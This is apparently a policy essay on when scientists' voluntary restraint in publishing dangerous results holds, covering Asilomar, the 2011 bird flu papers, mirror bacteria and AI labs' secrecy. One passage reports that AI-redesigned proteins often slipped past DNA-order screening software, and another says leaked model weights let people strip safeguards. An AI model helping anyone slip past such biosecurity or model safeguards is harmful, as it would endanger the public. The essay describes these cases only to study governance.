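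Berg maintained that the scientists had won the public's trust by raising the alarm against their own interests and arguing in front of reporters. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, accepts that self-regulation can secure scientists' autonomy in the short run but thinks it has since bred distrust. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the participants as performing responsibility by announcing limits on themselves before anyone else could impose them. The lawyers' warning supports this reading. The limits may still have been sincere, and the 1976 guidelines were strict, but the warning suggests that fear of legislation contributed to the limits as much as fear of the microbes did.

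Trust is hard to measure over fifty years, so neither side can prove its case. But both Berg and Imperiale doubted that the meeting could be repeated. Berg thought commercial interests and entrenched opposition would now get in the way. Imperiale stresses that the tools have become cheap and that many more people have them.

### Journal editors agree to reject dangerous papers

The Asilomar conference addressed the risk of accidents. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, American officials and some biologists began to worry that published research would help terrorists. George Poste, who chaired a Pentagon task force on bioterrorism, said that biology had to "lose its innocence".

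In January 2003, journal editors, scientists and officials met in Washington, and 32 of them signed the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). The signatories included the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and Eckard Wimmer, whose laboratory had caused alarm the year before by building poliovirus from scratch. They agreed that some information was too risky to publish, although they could not define it. If an editor concluded that the harm of publishing a paper outweighed the benefit, the paper should "be modified, or not be published". Hagmann reports in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some observers saw the statement as a move to pre-empt government regulation.

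Unlike the editors of 1940, these editors had no central committee, and each journal decided for itself. They hardly ever found anything to stop. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) collected the few figures that journals and funders had released.

| Reviewer and period | Items received | Flagged on security grounds | Refused on those grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology journals, after 2003 | 16,000 manuscripts (a sample) | 3 | Not reported |
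| Nature Publishing Group, 2005–2008 | 74,000 biology papers | 28 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, a British funder, to the end of 2006 | Not reported | 3 proposals | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust, 2009 to early 2014 | Not reported | 2 proposals | 0 (both failed on scientific merit) |

Many journals did not check whether the research submitted to them could be misused. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that David Resnik and colleagues surveyed 400 life-science journals and got 155 replies. Only 7.7 per cent of these, about a dozen, had a written policy on such research.

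Rappert thinks the low numbers reflect how reviewers do the job, though they could instead mean that little research is dangerous. Reviewers look at one paper at a time, and each adds so little to what others have published that it is hard to object to any single one. They also assume research is beneficial but expect somebody to demonstrate the risks. Few biologists know how to do that, because it requires knowing what terrorists want and are able to do.

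Some scientists hold back before they send a paper to an editor. In a 2007 survey of American scientists, nearly one in six said they had changed what they studied, whom they worked with or what they told others because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16 per cent of those approached completed the survey, and people who worry about the subject were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be much lower. Even so, authors' decisions may have kept more research out of print than the journals' reviews did.

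### The bird flu papers of 2011

The system's hardest test came in 2011. The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin separately produced altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta that September. He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

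The editors asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel the US government set up in 2004. In December its members voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. They wanted the journals to report the main finding, that the virus could adapt to spread between mammals, but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Authorised researchers would get the full version. The board had no legal power over the journals and could only advise them, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* notes. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* finds no precedent for withholding the results of publicly funded research after submission.

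In January 2012 about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a moratorium on experiments of this kind. They planned a 60-day pause, but it lasted about a year. As in 1974, scientists in a small field were able to stop work together while they argued about the rules, but the attempt to withhold the results was much less successful.

One difficulty was that nobody had a way to share the details with only some people. American policy since 1985 had been to either classify research or leave it open, with "nothing in between", as *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* puts it. Classifying the papers made no sense because two university laboratories, one of them in the Netherlands, had already done the work in the open. So when the redaction plan ran into trouble, the practical options were to publish everything or nothing.

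In February, participants at a meeting at the World Health Organization heard unpublished data and favoured full publication. The researchers revised their papers, and the American board, the NSABB, met again on 29 and 30 March. Its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board now voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 to support publishing the findings of Fouchier's, subject to some scientific clarifications.

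The majority concluded that Fouchier's airborne virus was not also highly lethal, so his paper would not enable anyone to do harm soon. They also expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and feared that countries where H5N1 was circulating would stop cooperating if the United States appeared to be keeping useful information from them. The minority thought that the altered virus seemed as dangerous as the original and that the paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted that surveillance was good enough to use the findings.

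The majority had a reasonable case, since they had heard evidence that was not available in December. But one member complained, in a letter that reached the press, of a bias towards finding a solution, which he thought had more to do with "how to get us out of this difficult situation" than with weighing risks. The majority's case may have been reasonable even if he was right about the bias. All 18 members agreed that the country urgently needed a way to share sensitive results with selected people, and the lack of one made the reversal more convenient.

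Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) reports that a Dutch minister told parliament on 7 March that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required an export permit. Fouchier said he would never apply for one to publish a scientific paper. Officials said he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 if he published without one. According to The Scientist's *H5N1 Researcher Continues Legal Battle*, he applied under protest. He had the permit by 27 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

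His employer then challenged the licence requirement in court as a matter of principle. A district court ruled for the government in September 2013. In July 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling because Fouchier had already applied for and received a licence, so there was nothing left to decide. *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015) describes the outcome, which left the underlying question unsettled. The threat of prison had made Fouchier apply for the licence. Neither the American board nor the journals had that kind of power, and the Dutch government, which did, approved the paper.

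The dispute delayed publication by some months. It could not have kept the main result secret, because Fouchier had described it at a conference before anyone reviewed his paper, and the board wanted people to know about it. The board also noted that both teams had used well-known techniques and that other laboratories were likely to consider similar experiments. Its members concluded that officials should identify dangerous research before it starts, because it is much too late to do so once the manuscript is finished.

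*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists other disputes, before and after this one, over the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists reconstructed in 2005, and over horsepox and another strain of bird flu. The reviewers eventually chose to publish in all of these cases too.

### The botulinum sequence

Scientists at California's public health department withheld the genetic sequence of a toxin that causes botulism, a rare form of poisoning. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins that each work against particular types of the bacterial toxin. In 2013 the scientists reported what they believed was a new type, the first in about forty years, which existing antitoxins did not seem to stop. According to Rappert, they consulted several federal agencies and decided not to release the sequence until someone had developed a treatment. The journal agreed to print their paper without the sequence,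 and they did not deposit it in the public databases where biologists normally put such data.

The arrangement was easy to keep because very few people had to agree to it and no rival group had the same sample. But the reason for it turned out to be mistaken. In 2015, scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), who had obtained the bacterium, reported that the toxin was closely related to known types and that an antitoxin already in stock neutralised it.

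Anyone with the sequence could have compared it with those of other toxins and seen which antitoxins were worth testing. Withholding it therefore probably prolonged the belief that the toxin was untreatable, although it is impossible to say by how much, since other laboratories also needed the bacterium itself to run the test. The caution was understandable, because an untreatable toxin is about as good a reason for secrecy as biology offers. But the sequence was to stay secret until a treatment was found, and keeping it secret made it harder for other researchers to notice that a treatment already existed.

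### Tiered access for AI-designed proteins

The mechanism that the American board had wanted in 2012 was seriously tried in October 2025. Companies that make DNA to order check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that artificial intelligence could redesign harmful proteins so that the screening software often missed them. The team designed the proteins on computers and made none of them. Before publishing, it worked with screening companies for months on a correction, which raised the detection rate for the most worrying designs to about 97 per cent.

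The paper gives the general method and the results. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code and sorts them into tiers by the harm they could do. Applicants state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. Experts review each request, and applicants who get access to sensitive material sign an agreement on how they will use it. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this, and the terms allow IBBIS to release material more widely if the danger passes. *Science* accepted the arrangement in place of the usual full disclosure. Microsoft believed this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed such an arrangement.

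This scheme meets the objection that defeated redaction in 2012, since someone now holds the missing details and has rules for sharing them. Other scientists can still check the work, which was not possible with the botulinum sequence. However, the scheme suits this case particularly well because the people who most needed the details were a small number of screening companies that already had them. It also offers little protection against rediscovery, because the team used publicly available design tools and the published paper reports that the approach works. The tiers should deter someone who wants ready-made material, but would do less to stop a skilled group willing to repeat the work. A vetting committee also offers no remedy if an approved user passes the files on.

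### The call not to build mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. The scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise it and that it could spread through people, animals and plants.

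Nobody can yet build such an organism, and the scientists thought it was at least a decade away. This makes the appeal easier to accept than a ban on something laboratories are already doing. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the signatories, had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. Few other careers depend on making one, and no group is about to lose the credit for being first. As at Asilomar, the warning has come from people who would otherwise have done the work.

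In their 1974 letter, Berg's group asked for a delay until a meeting, whereas these scientists want researchers to stay away indefinitely. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, some of them took the question to a fiftieth-anniversary conference at Asilomar in February 2025, which had about 300 participants and, unlike the original, included biological weapons in its programme. Later that year a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on mirror cells.

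Most of the remaining disagreement is about where to stop. Individual mirror-image molecules are useful as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and the scientists who signed the appeal want that work to continue. Some chemists object to limits on the larger molecular machinery that lies between a single molecule and a living cell. An early limit would be more secure, since it would keep the last steps out of reach, but it would also block more useful research and so lose the appeal some of its support. The appeal has no legal force, and although it is holding for now, nobody is yet able to break it.

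### Government rules on dangerous pathogen research

The American government followed the advisory board's advice to intervene earlier. In March 2012, during the bird flu dispute, it issued a policy for reviewing federally funded research that could be directly misused. In October 2014 it stopped funding some experiments that might make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous. It resumed the funding in December 2017 under a new review procedure. A broader policy, which put more responsibility on universities, was to take effect on 6 May 2025.

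The day before, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order ended federal funding in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful. It suspended such funding elsewhere until a new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. That summer NIH suspended dozens of projects.

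NIH used the same means in 1976, on a smaller scale and with more agreement from the people affected. Scientists in the field drew up the Asilomar rules, so they had reason to defend them, and laboratories could keep working by following them. The 2025 order stopped work first and gave officials 120 days to write the rules. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy, so the suspended projects had no rules under which to resume.

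A funder can restrict only the research it pays for. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* explains that the NIH contract supporting Fouchier's laboratory required it to follow American rules. But his department had been considering the work since 1997, before it had that money, and a laboratory determined to go ahead could look for another sponsor. To address this gap, the 2025 order asked officials for a plan to cover research without federal funding, which might require new legislation.

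## Which conditions decide whether voluntary restraint holds?

Voluntary restraint has usually held when few groups could break it and they lost little credit by staying silent. It has usually failed when someone outside the agreement could publish the same result within months. Gatekeepers help mostly by replacing many separate decisions with one. Foreign rivalry can strengthen or weaken restraint. Simple arithmetic shows why these conditions matter, but there are too few cases to measure how much each contributes.

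### Why more groups make a secret harder to keep

Suppose that N groups can each reach a dangerous result, and that each publishes it with probability p. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is

P(secret holds) = (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each group independently has a 5 per cent chance of publishing in any given year, four groups will keep a secret for a year 81 per cent of the time, and forty groups only 13 per cent. Time has the same effect as numbers, so four groups are as likely to keep a secret for ten years as forty groups are to keep it for one. A pause with a planned end, like the one molecular biologists observed in 1974, is therefore much easier to keep than an indefinite secret.

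The simple formula assumes that groups decide independently, which is doubtful because researchers read the same news and fear the same wars. Suppose that forty groups never publish in wartime, that each publishes with probability 0.10 in peacetime, and that war and peace are equally likely. The average p is still 0.05, but the secret holds 51 per cent of the time. Influences that act on everyone at once therefore make a secret safer than the formula suggests. Dependence can also weaken restraint, because once one group publishes, the others have less reason to hold back their next results. This happened at Columbia in 1939 after the Paris paper appeared.

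Whether a secret lasts depends on how many groups can get the result, but each group decides whether to publish based on how many it thinks can. In 1939 Fermi and the French team assumed they had many rivals, although Weart points out that detecting the neutrons from fission took ingenuity, a powerful radioactive source and an interest in chain reactions.

### The unilateralist's curse

Researchers can reveal too much even when none of them cares about credit. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several agents who all want what is best for everyone. Each agent estimates the value of an action, such as publishing a result, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The estimates contain independent random errors. If the action is harmful, the chance that at least one of the N agents wrongly goes ahead is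 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is now the chance that any one agent makes that mistake.

Suppose the action is harmful by an amount equal to the typical size of the errors (one standard deviation). A single agent then goes ahead 16 per cent of the time, while the chance that at least one agent does so is about 50 per cent with four agents and 82 per cent with ten. The most optimistic agent decides for everyone, even though the agents are unselfish and unbiased on average.

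The same problem arises in reverse when a project needs everyone's consent, as a secrecy agreement does, because the agent most pessimistic about its value can then block it. Joliot could have ruined the 1939 plan even if he had not cared about credit, by judging the danger to be smaller than Szilard did.

One of the three remedies Bostrom and his co-authors propose is for agents to share their evidence and reasoning before they decide. But when a result is dangerous, sharing the evidence may disclose the information they are deciding whether to withhold. Szilard faced this problem in 1940, when he could not fully warn Berkeley without revealing which measurement mattered.

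Agents who cannot talk to each other can require a higher estimate of an action's value before they act. An agent's choice matters only if all the others have decided not to act, which is a reason for the agent to doubt its own judgement. In one version of the model, the best threshold is about half a standard deviation above zero for two agents and one standard deviation above zero for four.

The remaining remedy is to keep one's opinion but let others decide, or "comply in action, defy in thought". Agents might follow an existing institution, take a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. The paper's examples include the security screening that journals adopted in 2003 and the 1974 moratorium. Fermi did much the same when he agreed in March 1939 to go along with the majority. But deference works only among people who accept the same authority, and Joliot had no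 part in that decision.

How bad the curse is depends on how people reason. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, models agents who take into account what the others must have thought. Suppose there are 15 agents, each with a 75 per cent chance of judging correctly whether a paper would do good. If each follows only its own impression, a harmful paper has a 99 per cent chance of being published. If all of them reason strategically, an agent with a favourable impression publishes only about 15 per cent of the time, and by the post's formulas the chance of a harmful publication falls to about 43 per cent. With a majority vote it is under 2 per cent, so in this model private caution helps much less than a joint decision.

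One objection to deferring to peers is that much progress has come from people who defied them. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought he should not. They reply that people may be more likely to remember defiance that turned out well, and that a vote including the public might have supported him. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks that institutions often deal with the problem already. For example, a chemist can safely send a promising but doubtful drug on for testing, because later trials are designed to find its side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies. Publishing a weapon design or a pathogen's sequence is a clear case, because no one can withdraw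 it later.

### When does it pay a group to withhold?

Real researchers do care about credit. A simple rule, meant only as an illustration, shows how that changes their decision. Let V be the value of priority to a group, L the harm it expects from disclosure, measured by how much the group cares about it, and h the chance that all the other groups withhold. A group that stays silent gives up V. Its silence prevents the harm only if everybody else stays silent too. It therefore withholds when

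h × L > V.

Suppose the group regards the harm as twice as important as the credit (L = 2V) and thinks each other group is 90 per cent likely to stay silent. With three others, the chance that they all stay silent (h) is 0.9³, or 0.73. Silence then prevents an expected harm of 1.46V, which is more than the credit the group gives up, so it stays silent. With ten others, h is 0.35 and the expected benefit of silence is only 0.70V, so the group publishes. It stays silent only if there are six others or fewer. In this example, all eleven groups publish even though each would prefer that they all stayed silent.

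The rule is too pessimistic in treating the loss of credit as total. In Hill and Stein's research on races in structural biology, reported by Kellogg Insight (2025), second-place projects were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal, so they kept most of their chance of doing so. But V should be the loss that scientists expect, which in that field was much larger than the actual loss.

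Economists have tested a similar dilemma in the laboratory with the minimum-effort game, in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7 and the payoff depends on that number and the lowest in the group. In the version in Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, everyone earns 90 cents if all choose 7. A player who chooses 1 is sure of 30 cents, while one who chooses 7 loses 30 cents if anybody else chooses 1. If the others choose only 7 or 1, choosing 7 has the higher expected payoff when the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half, which is the same condition as in the example with L = 2V.

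Weber collected the results of earlier experiments, in which 86 per cent of pairs had reached the best outcome by the fifth round, but only 18 per cent of groups of three had. None of the groups of six had reached it, and every group of eight or more had fallen to the worst outcome. Unlike scientists, these players could not talk to each other, but Weber notes that large groups find coordination difficult even with communication.

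He then got some large groups to succeed by starting with two players and gradually adding others until there were twelve. When the newcomers could see how the group had played so far, several groups kept choosing numbers above the minimum, and some stayed at 7. When newcomers could not see the history, every group ended at 1, as did all the groups that began with twelve.

American physicists built up their restraint in a similar way in 1940. Szilard withheld his own paper, then persuaded Anderson and Turner to do the same, and he could tell Turner that another author was already keeping quiet. In 1939 he had won some early support but did not tell Joliot about most of it, so Joliot was rather like a newcomer who could not see the history. The parallel is suggestive, though Joliot also had his own reasons to publish.

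The rule also shows what an organiser can change. The table starts from the example with ten other groups, in which restraint fails. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| Change | Expected harm prevented (h × L) | Cost of silence | Does the group withhold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70V | V | No |
| A certified date halves the credit lost | 0.70V | 0.50V | Yes |
| War doubles the harm expected | 1.39V | V | Yes |
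| A gatekeeper stops four breaches in five | 1.63V | V | Yes |

A certified date makes it easier to stay silent only if the field later honours it, and it helps little if a rival publishes first and gets the public recognition. Google kept the credit another way in 2026, when Babbush and Neven announced the improved quantum attack with a proof that it existed. The team gained recognition at once without publishing its circuits.

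Announcing a secret discovery to claim credit for it can make the secret less secure. Gidney warned that such an announcement could increase the number of people working on a problem a hundredfold. If ten people each have one chance in a thousand of finding the method, there is a 99 per cent chance that it stays secret. With a thousand people, that chance falls to 37 per cent. A certified date that an editor keeps private does not attract this attention.

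A gatekeeper can raise h even if authors are no more willing to withhold their results, because they need its approval to publish. This works only for papers submitted to it. The *Physical Review* could hold back Columbia's results in 1939, but it had no control over what Joliot sent to *Nature*.

### Ten cases compared

The table lists the main attempts at voluntary restraint. It leaves out secrecy imposed by law and the British agency GCHQ's silence about public-key cryptography, since GCHQ is part of a government. The bird flu dispute appears twice because researchers succeeded in pausing their experiments, but the attempt to censor two papers failed.

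| Case | Groups able to break it | Incentives | Foreign competition | Gatekeeper | Ease of rediscovery | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two with results, perhaps a few more | Credit and hopes of nuclear power | Paris free to publish | Editor informed, but no control over Paris | Easy, within weeks | Failed |
| Fission, 1940 | Several American laboratories | Fear of Germany, certified dates, later paid war work | European rivals silent | Journal editors and Breit's subcommittee | Possible, but Germany made an error | Held until after the war |
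| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | IBM and the NSA | IBM could use the method without publishing | Unknown | None for outsiders | Slow, with few people looking | Held about 16 years |
| Recombinant DNA pause, 1974 | A small field | Short delay shared by all | Appeal covered every country | None at first | No result to rediscover | Held seven months |
| NSA review of papers, from 1981 | A few dozen cryptographers, later many more | Most papers appeared unchanged | Researchers abroad outside it | NSA, advisory only | Varied by paper | Few requests, then lapsed |
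| Bird flu papers, 2011 | Two teams | Important papers already written | One team was Dutch | Two journals and an advisory board | Fairly easy, with known techniques | Both papers published |
| Bird flu pause, 2012 | A small field | Delay shared by all | American and Dutch teams both joined | None | No result to rediscover | Held about a year |
| Botulinum sequence, 2013 | One team | Paper published without the sequence | No known rival | The journal agreed | Hard without the bacterium | Held at first, but delayed useful knowledge |
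| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | None yet | Few careers depend on it | No known race | Appeal to funders | Nobody can make one yet | Holding, but untested |
| Google's quantum circuits, 2026 | One team, with others able to repeat the work | Credit through a proof | A researcher in France | None | Easy, with the key idea in print | Matched in two months |

### How well does each factor fit?

Having only a few research groups seems almost necessary for voluntary restraint to hold, but far from sufficient. In no case in the table did a large, scattered field keep a specific result secret without a gatekeeper. But the two clearest failures, in 1939 and 2011, each involved only about two teams with a result to withhold. When both teams badly want to publish, an agreement can still fail, since either can end it by refusing.

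Incentives fit the cases rather better. IBM could build its discovery into a product, the botulinum team still published a paper, and the biologists of 1974 were delayed by months but did not lose a discovery. Herbert Anderson is the obvious exception, because he withheld his doctoral thesis in 1940 with much to lose and no compensation. Google is a different kind of exception, because it arranged to keep its credit but still lost the secret. Low V makes a group willing to stay silent, but it does not stop others from finding the result.

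Gatekeepers explain much of the difference between the two fission cases, but the bird flu papers show their limits. Only two journals had to cooperate, and their editors took the advisory board's concerns seriously, but the board then changed its mind. A gatekeeper makes a decision easier to enforce, whether the decision is to withhold research or to publish it. The DNA pause succeeded before any gatekeeper oversaw it.

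How easily others could rediscover a result explains why restraint failed at Google and much of why it held at IBM. It explains the 1940 fission case poorly, because German physicists made their own carbon measurement within a year and were misled only because their graphite was impure. The organisers in New York could not have counted on that error.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that attempts to separate secret from open science never achieved anything "more than transient, lasting perhaps half a decade". The carbon measurement, which stayed secret from the spring of 1940 until after the war, fits his estimate well, and so does public-key cryptography, which academics found six years after GCHQ. But differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for about sixteen years, and Google's circuits for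 only two months. The number of outsiders working on the same problem is probably a better guide to how long a secret will last.

Agreements to forgo work have a better record in the table than agreements to withhold results. A pause delays everyone together, and nobody yet has a finished paper to give up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may agree to prohibit research when they are unsure they can contain a new threat. The cases support this for short pauses, but much less for lasting prohibitions. The biologists soon resumed nearly everything, and the appeal against creating mirror bacteria is untested because nobody is able to create them yet.

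### What ten cases cannot show

Ten cases are too few to separate the effects of five factors, which have 32 possible combinations even if each is simply present or absent. Between 1939 and 1940 the war, the use of editors and the behaviour of rivals all changed at nearly the same time, so nobody can tell which would have been enough alone for restraint to hold.

The choice of cases adds a bias that is hard to correct. Historians hear about secrets that came out and organisers who left letters. A scientist who quietly drops a dangerous idea leaves no record, so if nobody rediscovers it, the table misses a case of completely successful restraint. Failures can disappear too, when a scientist considers asking colleagues to keep quiet but gives up before writing to anyone.

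The cases also influenced each other. Breit learned from Szilard, and journalists compared the biologists of 1974 with the physicists of 1939. Nearly all the organisers were American or worked with Americans, so the table is weak evidence of how scientists behave where the state already controls publication. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that draws lessons for artificial intelligence from nuclear history, finds that researchers disagree about the role of secrecy, which is unsurprising given how thin the evidence is.

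### Does foreign rivalry help restraint or destroy it?

A foreign rival can have two opposite effects. A shared enemy makes disclosure look more dangerous, which raises L. But a competitor outside the agreement may find the result anyway, in which case everyone's silence is wasted. If r is the chance that an outsider does so, the rule becomes

h × (1 − r) × L > V.

If there are three other groups, each 90 per cent reliable, and L = 2V, restraint is worthwhile only when r is below 31 per cent. If fear of an enemy doubles L, that threshold rises to 66 per cent. Fear of a rival therefore supports restraint while the rival is behind, but stops doing so once the rival is likely to find the result for itself.

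Some experimental evidence supports the shared-enemy effect. In *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*, Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002) had pairs of seven-student groups play the minimum-effort game. In one version, only the group with the higher minimum got paid, and a tie paid both groups half. By the tenth and last round, the average minimum was 4.1, compared with about 2.2 in groups that did not compete. Telling groups how the others were doing, without making them compete, had no effect. A milder contest for a bonus also helped.

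These students had a rival to beat, but the rival could not ruin their cooperation from outside. A foreign laboratory can ruin scientists' agreement to withhold results by publishing its own, as a friendly laboratory did in 1939, although the physicists' shared enemy was Germany. Joliot's group wanted the same recognition as the Columbia physicists. German scientists working for the Army after the war began were not publishing on fission, so they could not take the credit. Hostile governments compete to use a discovery, and one side's secrecy can protect the other's claim to have made it first.

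The refugees already had a strong fear of Germany when their plan failed, so fear alone was not enough. By June 1940, leading American scientists such as Lawrence had come to share that fear.

A shared enemy is much less helpful to people who want to forgo research, because if they stop, the enemy may be the only one to continue. Bostrom and colleagues describe the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that fission could lead to an immensely powerful explosion and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues credit him with triggering the British project, but this overstates his role, since George Thomson had warned the British government in spring 1939. Still, Rotblat helped produce results because of the same threat that persuaded Americans to withhold theirs.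 He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German danger.

The biologists who paused their research were competing with other laboratories, which could all stop at once, and they did not think they were racing an enemy. If the scientists at Asilomar had known about the Soviet weapons programme, some might have argued for going faster.

### Does disclosure help attackers or defenders more?

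An agreement to keep research secret can hold and still do harm, because the people who need protection may need the same information as the people who threaten them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have discovered its contents anyway or if they lack the skill to use them. The attackers who gain most can apply the knowledge but not find it themselves, a position Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

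Publication helps defenders if it leads them to an effective remedy they can distribute cheaply. Conditions are most favourable in software, where a company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to users automatically. Security researchers usually wait before publishing a flaw, and the delay is useful because someone is repairing the flaw in the meantime.

Disclosing a flaw helps defenders less with locks than with software. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He acknowledged that there was no simple, fully effective remedy short of replacing the whole system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He was following the custom in computer security, where disclosure usually leads to repairs, but building owners would have had to change their locks by hand. The balance between helping attackers and helping defenders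 is worse still for nuclear weapons, because a centrifuge design does not help anyone protect themselves against a bomb.

L in the decision rule should therefore be the harm that attackers could do with the information, minus the harm that defenders could prevent with it. The preventable harm was close to zero for the carbon measurement of 1940, so secrecy did little to hinder defenders. It was probably large for the botulinum sequence and for differential cryptanalysis, which the designers of other ciphers needed to know about. Restraint held in both of these cases, but it kept useful knowledge from people who needed it.

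Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse for publishing that another group will soon publish the same thing. They would have researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" In the example with eleven groups, each one publishes because it expects another to, although all would be better off if none did. Asking this question removes the excuse for researchers who could follow a common rule, but an attacker may still be able to discover the result independently, which Shevlane and Dafoe count as a separate problem.

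It also does not settle how much defenders will benefit. Experts who have seen the same evidence can still disagree about this, as the members of the American advisory board did over the bird flu papers in 2012.

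## What do AI developers withhold today, and do those conditions hold?

The leading AI companies no longer publish how they train their best models, and most keep the models on their own servers. They also withhold much of the evidence about what those models can do. Most of this secrecy is good for business, so it would probably continue even if nobody thought AI was dangerous. The companies have been much less willing to forgo a capability that a rival could sell, and their closest competitors are only months behind.

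### From open papers to trade secrets

In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in enough detail for others to build one. In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text in fluent English. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it published a paper and a small version of the model but held back the full one. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

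By then two recent graduates of Brown University had built and released their own copy of the full GPT-2 model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI had withheld the model but published the method, and withholding only the model offers little protection when others can afford to repeat the work. The lack of misuse is hard to interpret, because GPT-2's text may have been too poor to be worth misusing.

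In March 2023 OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-4, selling access to the model but keeping the method secret. It left the model's size, hardware, training data and training method out of its technical report, citing both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Both were reasons to withhold the same details, so outsiders could not tell how much each mattered. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, also became more guarded. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that it was holding strategically important papers on generative AI for six months before publication.

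Physicists who stayed silent in 1939 gave up credit, but an AI company has a commercial reason to stay silent, because publishing a training method gives its competitors something they can use. Its researchers still lose credit, but they receive large salaries in return. In 1939, Szilard similarly wanted to pay young physicists for the papers they could not publish.

### Methods, weights and evidence

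AI companies keep training methods, model weights and evidence about capabilities secret, for partly different reasons. Training methods are the techniques and data that turn computing power into a capable model. Weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model and strip out its safeguards. Evidence about capabilities includes test results, records of how staff use unreleased models, and measurements of how fast the models are improving.

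| | Training methods | Weights | Evidence about capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company gains from secrecy | Rivals cannot copy its techniques | Customers must pay for access | Rivals cannot see its progress or plans |
| How the information could get out | Staff change jobs, or a rival rediscovers the method | Theft, or a decision to publish | Leaks, outside evaluators, demands from lawmakers |
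| What harm disclosure could do | More developers reach dangerous capabilities sooner | Criminals get the model without safeguards | Rivals learn which research pays off |
| Who needs it for protection | Researchers who study the safety of training | Researchers who study how models work | Governments and the public |

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute treat the security of weights and the security of methods as separate problems, and ask how developers could protect each and how governments could help.

 

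Developers disclose very little about training. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable figures for the computing used to train recent models. Its estimate of 10²⁷ operations was a guess based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing, and the analysis relied partly on leaked information that Mythos belonged to a new and larger class of model.

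### Anthropic restricts Mythos for two months

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its Mythos model to the public because it was unusually good at hacking. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. This resembles the usual practice for disclosing software flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

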